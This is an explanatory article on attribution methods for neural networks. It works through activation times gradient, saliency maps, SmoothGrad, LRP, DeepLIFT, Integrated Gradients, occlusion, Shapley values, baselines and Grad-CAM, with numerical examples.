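# Attribution in neural networks and its display alongside activations

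## What does attribution add to activation?

Attribution gives each part of an input, or each internal part of a neural network, a number that estimates how much it contributed to a particular output. Researchers use it to explain single decisions, such as why an image classifier chose "labrador retriever" for a photograph or why a language model continued a sentence with one word rather than another. They also commonly use activations, the internal values the network computes on the way to an answer. Activations are easy to record, but they show only what the network responded to, and a network can respond strongly to something that does not affect the answer. Some explanation interfaces therefore display attribution and activations together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents several such displays for image models, and similar ones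 now exist for language models.

### Units, activations and channels

A neural network transforms a list of numbers through a series of layers. For an image, the input list gives the red, green and blue values of every pixel. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights (constants set during training), adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer, so a classifier with 1,000 classes produces 1,000 logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution often targets a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability also changes when another class's logit changes.

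A *unit* is any internal quantity that can be given its own score, and its *activation* is the value it takes for a particular input. The smallest unit is a single neuron, though treating a group of neurons as one unit is often convenient.

Many image models are convolutional, including GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah and colleagues used. Each layer of a convolutional model runs the same detectors at every position in the image. The layer's activations form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position and one for the detector, or *channel*. A layer with a 14-by-14 grid of positions and 500 channels holds 98,000 activations for one photograph. A slice through the block at one position contains the responses of all 500 detectors there, and a slice at one channel is a map of where that detector responded. Some of GoogLeNet's channels correspond to recognizable things, and several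 respond to floppy ears, apparently with slightly different degrees of droop. Others are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

### How a transformer works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector starts a running sum at its token's position, and every layer adds its result to that sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component read from the stream and write back to it. *Attention heads* take information from the stream at one position and add it to the stream at another. *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers* work on each position separately, and their neurons resemble those of an image model.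 After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

The residual stream only adds up the outputs of the model's components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if one sets aside a rescaling step, the logit of the next token is therefore a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Each term is that component's direct contribution. The sum is less informative about early components than it looks, because an early head also alters what later layers compute, and this indirect influence is counted in the later layers' terms.

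### From activation to contribution

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions. They stress that every split needs a reference point, such as a black image or the average input, because a contribution is always a difference from that reference. For an internal unit, the simplest reference is an activation of zero.

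With that reference, the obvious way to find a unit's contribution is to set its activation to zero, leave everything before it unchanged, recompute the later layers and record how far the score falls. Changing a unit and measuring the result is called an *intervention*. It gives an exact answer but can take a lot of computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that a language model with N components requires N separate interventions on every prompt. In a large model, N can run to billions.

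The *gradient* offers a shortcut. The gradient of a score with respect to a unit is the rate at which the score changes as the unit's activation rises slightly while the network's other inputs to that point stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes the gradients for all units in a single backward pass through the network. Write h for the unit's present activation and s(h) for the score as a function of it. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the tangent line at h back to zero, gives

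s(0) ≈ s(h) − h · s′(h)

and rearranging gives the contribution:

s(h) − s(0) ≈ h · s′(h)

The right-hand side is *activation times gradient*. Olah and colleagues used this estimate throughout their interfaces, but noted that a designer could substitute almost any other method. The estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so in a convolutional layer, summing these products over positions gives the attribution of a channel, and summing them over channels gives the attribution of a position.

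Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived the formula in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* to decide which channels they could delete from an image model to make it faster. They applied it to the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and took the absolute value because they cared about the size of the change in the loss, not its direction. An explanation normally keeps the sign, because a negative contribution means the unit counted against the answer.

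### A worked example

Suppose that three units feed the logit for "labrador retriever", and that

score = 3h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0h₃

In this hypothetical example, h₁ responds to floppy ears, h₂ to fur and h₃ to grass. On one photograph, their activations are 2, 4 and 9. The gradients are the coefficients.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (floppy ears) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
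| h₂ (fur) | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| h₃ (grass) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to the full score of 8. Ranking the units by attribution exactly reverses their ranking by activation. A display that listed only the strongest activations would put grass at the top, which could lead readers to conclude that the model recognizes labradors by the grass around them.

Attribution alone also leaves out useful information. A list of contributions omits h₃, although h₃ does respond to grass and may matter a good deal to some other class. A contribution of 6 can come from an activation of 2 with a gradient of 3, or from an activation of 12 with a gradient of 0.5. In the first case the floppy ears are barely present but the output is very sensitive to them, while in the second they are strongly present but each unit of activation has little effect. Someone checking whether the model relies too much on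 faint evidence needs to see the activation beside the contribution to tell these cases apart.

The choice of reference matters even here. If h₂ is 4 on nearly every photograph, its contribution is 2 when measured against zero and 0 when measured against its average, and both figures are correct.

### How good is the estimate?

In the example, the estimate is exact because the score is a weighted sum. Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong. If a score equals h up to a maximum of 5, then at h = 9 the gradient is zero, and so is activation times gradient. Yet removing the unit would lower the score from 5 to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies a general weakness in the estimate, which is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters.

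Even so, the estimate usually predicts a unit's effect better than activation does. Molchanov and colleagues removed channels one at a time, 4,224 of them in the image model VGG-16, and ranked them by the measured change in loss. They then compared that ranking with others that take less computation, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. For VGG-16 adapted to tell 200 bird species apart, the correlation within layers was 0.56 for mean activation and 0.73 for activation times gradient. For AlexNet, an older model, on the general-purpose ImageNet collection, the figures were 0.09 and 0.58.

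I would not read those numbers as a clean win, though.

On AlexNet, the size of a channel's weights, which doesn't depend on the images, did almost as well (0.57). When Molchanov and colleagues ranked the channels of the bird model across all layers at once, the raw estimate fell to 0.14, below mean activation at 0.35. It rose to 0.73 only after they rescaled the scores layer by layer, and mean activation then reached 0.64. The target was also the average disturbance over many images, so the result only indirectly shows how well the estimate would explain a single image.

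For language models, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error more directly in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They replaced a component's activation with its value on an altered prompt, then compared the true change in the output with the gradient's estimate. Across 14 model-task pairs, the average error on the five most influential components ran from about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the 7th-largest measured effect, but the gradient's estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. Most of the error came from nonlinearities downstream of the component, so inspecting the component itself gives little warning of it.

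### What was detected, what contributed, what would change

Explanations of networks often confuse three questions: what the network detected, what contributed to its answer, and what would happen if something were different. Activation addresses the first question and attribution the second. Olah and colleagues made the same distinction when they considered how to group units for display. They suggested that a designer who cares about what would change the network's behavior should choose groups that preserve the gradients.

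Suppose a fourth unit, h₄, responds to dog collars and has a coefficient of 5, but the photograph contains no collar. Its activation and contribution are both 0, so it would not stand out in either column of the table. Yet raising h₄ by one would add 5 to the score, more than the same change to any other unit. The gradient measures this effect for small changes, but the slope may not stay the same over large ones, so measuring their effect requires an intervention.

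A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations in terms of many learned directions, called *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often choose a feature by the text that activates it, then amplify it to steer the model's writing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that responds strongly to tokens such as "primary" but did not meaningfully steer the text when amplified. At high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if completing "primary school". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) concludes more generally that a causal claim about a feature requires an intervention on it.

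Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions users rarely state. This matters most for claims about the world, such as whether a patient's age drives a diagnosis. Causal claims about a network's internals are easier to test, because an experimenter can set a unit to any value and rerun the model.

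### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose an interface shows the labrador example with floppy ears at the top. Most readers would accept this display whether or not it describes the model's computation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If a badly trained model identified labradors by grass, a faithful display would look absurd, which would help readers notice the model's flaw.

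The opposite case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there if it is plausible, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

They argue that people therefore cannot test faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but every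 highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it on some inputs. Activation times gradient fits that view well, since it gives a close estimate where the score is nearly linear in the unit and can be badly wrong elsewhere.

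Faithfulness remains difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Attributions to internal units are easier to check, because an experimenter can remove the unit and compare the result with the estimate. But the measured effect depends on whether the experimenter replaces the unit's value with zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

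## How is an output traced back to the input?

Most methods for attributing an output to pixels, image patches or tokens date from 2013 to 2017. Some send a signal backward through the network from the output score to the input. Others alter the input, rerun the network and measure how the score changes.

### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. In a linear classifier this is easy, because each pixel has a fixed weight and the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to a particular image x₀ it behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients:

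S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

Each pixel has three color values and therefore three gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the gradient with the largest absolute value. These values, drawn as an image, form an *attribution map*, also called a saliency map.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested its saliency maps by using them to locate objects. The network had been trained only on class labels, not object positions. The maps tended to mark the most distinctive part of an object, so a separate segmentation step filled in the rest. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on positions. The maps therefore contain rough information about where the object is.

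The values on the map are gradients, so they measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to it. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives *gradient × input*, which is activation times gradient applied to the input and is similarly unreliable where the score levels off.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the weakness with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

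f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both the gradient and gradient × input attribute 0 to x. Yet x is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1, so any sensible attribution has to credit x with that increase.

### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of real photographs also look speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that this happens because the gradient itself fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They altered an image gradually, by so little in total that the first and last versions looked identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel still varied sharply between them.

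Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps.

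Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because there was no correct map to compare against. They acknowledged that a speckled map could be an accurate picture of a network that really does rely on scattered pixels. According to Sarpong and Commey, averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, which is a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. If one takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of even the blurred network. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that the added noise pushes some samples outside the valid range of inputs, and attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these samples.

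The designer also has to choose how to color the map. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map can come out almost entirely black unless the designer caps those values. Smilkov and colleagues capped them at the 99th percentile. The sign of the gradient is informative for white digits on a black background, but often not for photographs, since a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. Smilkov and colleagues therefore found absolute values clearer for photographs.

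### Modified backward passes

Another way to get cleaner maps is to alter the backward pass. During ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes a gradient back only if its own input was positive. The deconvolution method that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) proposed in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* ignores the ReLU's input and passes a signal back only if that signal is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, required both conditions and called the result *guided backpropagation*. The three rules treat the same signals as follows:

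| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures, but it no longer computes the gradient of any function, and it discards signals that count against the class. It still returns 0 for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, because the ReLU is off there. Smilkov and colleagues found that it often failed on objects against a uniform background. When a picture contained two objects, it was the worst of the methods they compared at showing which pixels supported which class. Later randomization tests cast doubt on whether its maps depend much on what the network has learned.

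*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) replaces the gradient with a bookkeeping rule. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score itself, which they call the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, it supplied zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

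Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 received 6, 2 and −4 from three others. These add up to 4, so the three neurons get relevances of 6, 2 and −4. The last is negative because that neuron's input reduced the sum. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, back to the pixels.

The rule breaks down when the inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 received 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the two inputs get 30 and −29. The *epsilon rule* enlarges the denominator by a small constant ε:

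Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the two inputs get 15 and −14.5. These values are less extreme, but they add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. In practice, people often mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to classifiers of microscope images of tissue, with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the last layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers.

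Keeping the total constant is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues point out that one rule satisfies it while giving every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count against the answer. They present LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet, which leaves much of the choice to the user. Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's sum), applying the epsilon rule throughout reduces to gradient × input, so LRP adds nothing new in that case.

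*DeepLIFT* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) handles flat regions by running the network on a reference input as well as the real one. It then uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input where backpropagation would use a gradient. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with reference 0, moving x from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so x gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in f.

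Sundararajan and colleagues objected that both LRP and DeepLIFT can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both output 1, but DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives contributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, because f subtracts 1 at a later stage than g does. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a defect. It is one if the purpose is to explain how the output depends on the input, but someone who wants to know how the network carries out the calculation might reasonably accept different answers for different calculations.

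### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, *Integrated Gradients*, keeps true gradients but collects them along a path. It starts from a *baseline* input x′ (a black image, for example), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, averages each variable's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far that variable moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

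For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives a contribution of 1.

The contributions always add up to the change in the score between baseline and input:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called *completeness*. It holds because each small step along the path changes the score by the sum, over all variables, of gradient times movement, and these changes add up to the full change. Users can also check the arithmetic against it. A computer approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total to within 5% of the correct figure, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. With a single point, at the input itself, and a baseline of zero, the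 method becomes gradient × input.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the contributions, which any other path from baseline to input would divide differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only single path that always gives equal credit to two variables that play the same role and have the same values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four alternative sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a specified class of methods.

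The best early evidence that the method was useful came from faults it exposed. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, the method assigned identical contributions to several atoms even though they had different neighbors. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms and their bonds. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for, "how many" counted toward a numeric answer, which makes sense, but the name "charles" counted toward a yes-or-no answer. The molecule case is more convincing because one can confirm the fault by reading the network's design, without trusting the attribution.

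### Occlusion and learned masks

One can also avoid gradients altogether. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This is *occlusion*, and the contribution of a patch p is

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

Occlusion only requires running the model, so it works on systems whose internals are inaccessible. It is also less affected by flat regions. In the one-input example, replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1, which is the correct attribution.

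Occlusion can miss redundant features. Suppose a dog classifier's score is the larger of two numbers, one for the left ear and one for the right, and both equal 1. Covering either ear leaves the score at 1, so both ears get a contribution of 0, although covering both would reduce the score to 0. A larger patch might cover both ears, but it would also make the map less precise. The choice of replacement pixels also matters. A gray square in the middle of a photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

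Learned masks address redundancy by searching over combinations of pixels. Sarpong and Commey describe the version that Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2017. Let mᵢ be 1 where the mask removes a pixel and 0 where it leaves the pixel alone, with values in between allowed. The search looks for the mask that minimizes

f(x with m removed) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ + μ TV(m)

The first term rewards a low score, the second penalizes large masks, and the third (TV stands for total variation) penalizes ragged ones. In the dog example, such a mask would cover both ears. Later variants fix the mask's size in advance, which avoids having to choose λ. RISE, a similar method, skips the optimization. It applies many random masks and credits each pixel with the model's average score over the masks that left it visible. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to predict a good mask directly, which is much faster for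 each image, but that network also needs to be checked.

### Shapley values

When variables interact, their contributions depend on the order in which they change. Let

f = x₁ × x₂

at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). The score rises from 0 to 6. If x₁ rises first, the score stays at 0 until x₂ follows, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ rises first, x₁ gets all of it. On the straight path, both rise together. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the path, and x₁ moves by 2, so x₁ gets 3. For x₂, the average gradient is 1 and the distance is 3, which also makes 3.

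| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ first | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Raise x₂ first | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley average | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion, one variable at a time | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The last two methods count the interaction twice, because without either variable the product is zero.

The *Shapley value* averages a variable's contribution over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members. If v(S) is the score when only the variables in the set S are present, and there are d variables in all, then

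φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The contributions add up to the full change in score. In the example with the two ears, each ear gets 0.5.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight path from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole change of 1. The Shapley average gives each variable 0.5. Neither answer seems clearly better, and Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference somewhat subjective.

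The formula requires the score for every subset of variables, which makes 2ᵈ subsets. Twenty variables already need about a million runs of the model. *SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of cheaper approximations. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of masks, each of which keeps some variables and replaces the rest.
2. Run the model on each masked input.
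3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which variables the mask kept, and read the contributions off its coefficients.

The fit gives the most weight to masks that keep almost none or almost all of the variables. With ten variables, a mask that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. If the fit uses these weights and every possible mask, its coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly, while a smaller sample of masks gives an estimate.

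*LIME*, published a year earlier by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, also fits a linear formula to masked inputs. It gives most weight to inputs that resemble the original and usually sets small coefficients to zero to keep the explanation short. Its coefficients therefore approximate the model's behavior near one input and need not match Shapley values.

All of these methods depend on how they treat a variable as absent. Suppose a loan model uses a person's income and tax bill. Replacing the income with an average while keeping a very large tax bill creates an almost impossible applicant, and the model's score for that applicant may mean little. One can instead fill in an income typical of people with that tax bill, but then a variable that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Researchers have defended both choices, according to Sarpong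 and Commey. They recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values state which kind they computed.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline. If the baseline is black, that difference is zero for every black pixel, and so is the pixel's contribution. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. A method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value will never highlight the ball.

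A two-pixel version shows what happens with other baselines. The score is the brightness of a background pixel minus that of a ball pixel. The background is white (1) and the ball is black (0), so the score is 1.

| Baseline | Contribution of the ball | Contribution of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Gray (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 1 and is correct. The picture's white background stands out when the baseline is black, and the black ball stands out when the baseline is white.

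Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal. All three baselines here score exactly zero, so the first condition doesn't help choose among them. Using that condition alone can also mislead, because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". Contributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the microscope. The second condition rules out such a picture but still allows black, gray and random noise.

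Other common baselines are a blurred copy of the image and the average training image, which for ImageNet is a uniform gray. One can also repeat the calculation from many real training images and average the results, which avoids giving any one color special status but requires more computation. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the token vectors to zero. No real text corresponds to that input, but they argue that it works because training tends to shrink the vectors of unimportant words.

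The choice of baseline has large effects in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most contributions. They don't consider this a failure if the researcher states the baseline and doesn't present the result as the only possible one. That seems right, but readers can't tell what a heatmap's colors represent unless the baseline is given beside it.

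### Cost

The table lists how many forward and backward passes through the network each method needs to explain one prediction. The counts for occlusion and greedy search assume a particular grid or number of regions.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1, plus 1 for the reference | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
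| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| Occlusion, 14-by-14 grid of patches | 197 | 0 |
| Learned mask | 1 per optimization step | 1 per optimization step |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, one reference | 1 per sampled mask | 0 |
| Greedy search over 64 regions | about 2,080 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 variables | about 1 million | 0 |

Perturbation methods rarely work with single pixels, because even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them, too many to perturb one at a time. People group the pixels into patches first. Gradient methods need the same number of passes however many pixels there are. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the mask-sampling methods can process many inputs in one batch, which takes less time than running them one by one.

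### Transformers

The weights that a transformer's attention heads assign to the tokens they read from cannot by themselves identify what a prediction depended on, though they resemble a built-in attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues warned early on, about an older kind of network, that attention weights leave out the other routes by which a token can influence the output. Sarpong and Commey cite later work in which quite different attention weights produced nearly the same predictions.

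They name two methods as standard for transformers, from a literature search that runs to the end of 2024. *Attention rollout* multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together, after averaging each with the identity matrix, which stands for the information that stays at its own position in the residual stream:

Ã = Π (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2

The calculation leaves out the MLP layers. It also doesn't depend on which output is being traced, so "cat" and "dog" get the same map.

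The other method adapts relevance propagation to transformers, sending the score back through both the attention and the MLP layers while keeping the total constant at each one. This is harder than in an ordinary network because an attention head multiplies each value it reads by an attention weight, and both depend on the input, as in the example f = x₁ × x₂. Applying gradient × input to each factor separately would count the product twice. Holding the attention weights fixed avoids this by giving all the credit to the values, but then the tokens that determined where the head attended get none. Splitting the credit equally, as the Shapley average does, gives those tokens a share.

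For image models, recent work has moved toward searching for the right mask. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, study CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, and two small multimodal language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Their baselines still include the plain gradient and a form of Integrated Gradients. But they argue that in multimodal models, gradients through the image encoder are unreliable because the answer depends on how the image and the text interact.

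The established search method is greedy. It divides the image into regions, adds the region that raises the score most, and repeats until none are left. With 64 regions, that takes 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 forward passes, and it can miss two regions that are informative only together. Gu and colleagues' alternative, TRACE, looks for the best mask of a fixed size:

1. Sample many masks that each keep exactly k regions.
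2. Run the model on each and keep the highest-scoring masks.
3. Make the regions in those masks more likely to appear in the next sample, and repeat.

The amount of computation depends on the number of rounds and samples, not on the number of regions. For a language model, the score is the probability of the first token of its answer.

Gu and colleagues then used the masks to correct hallucinated answers on RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about images. Intervening with a single mask corrected 94.44% of the cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which shows that the masks identify regions that control the answer. The evidence that search gives the most faithful attributions is weaker, because the search directly maximizes the model's score on masked images, and the insertion and deletion tests that Gu and colleagues use to rank the methods measure nearly the same thing.

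## How is an output traced back to units inside the network?

A network's output is a function of any layer's activations, just as it is of the input, so most attribution methods for pixels and tokens also work on internal units. The reference usually changes to a value of the unit, such as zero or its activation on another prompt.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced *class activation mapping* (CAM) for convolutional networks of one particular design. After the last convolutional layer, these networks replace each channel's map with its average over all positions, and a linear layer turns the averages into logits. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and wₖ the channel's weight for the class. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

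S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ ]

The second form only reorders the sums. The bracket is one position's contribution, up to the factor 1/Z, and the brackets for all positions form the class activation map. The map is exact because everything after the last convolutional layer is linear.

Most networks lack this design, and retraining one to fit it has a price. For VGG-16, the retrained version misclassified 33.4% of ImageNet images, against 30.4% for the original. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by replacing the weight wₖ with the channel's average gradient:

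αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Here y is the class's logit and L is the map. On a network of the original design, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from its scale and the ReLU. Grad-CAM also works for any other output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption.

Take a layer with three channels and a 2-by-2 grid of positions:

| | Weight | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
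|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Channel 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM map | | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The strongest activation in the layer, the 6 at the bottom right, vanishes from the map, leaving the same blank as a position where the network detected nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other classes, and because maps without it located objects less well. The ReLU makes sense for finding an object, but when the map is used to explain a decision, it removes part of the explanation, the evidence against the class.

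Averaging the gradients can lose information too. Suppose a channel supports the class at the top left (gradient 1), counts against it at the bottom right (gradient −1), and has no effect elsewhere. Its average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel zero weight. If its only activation is a 4 at the top left, activation times gradient would attribute 4 to that position.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with the object's true position. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, the error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM, 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for plain gradient maps. With five guesses per image, CAM had a slightly lower error rate than Grad-CAM (45.1% against 46.4%). Object location is an imperfect test of faithfulness because a faithful map should highlight the background when the network relies on it.

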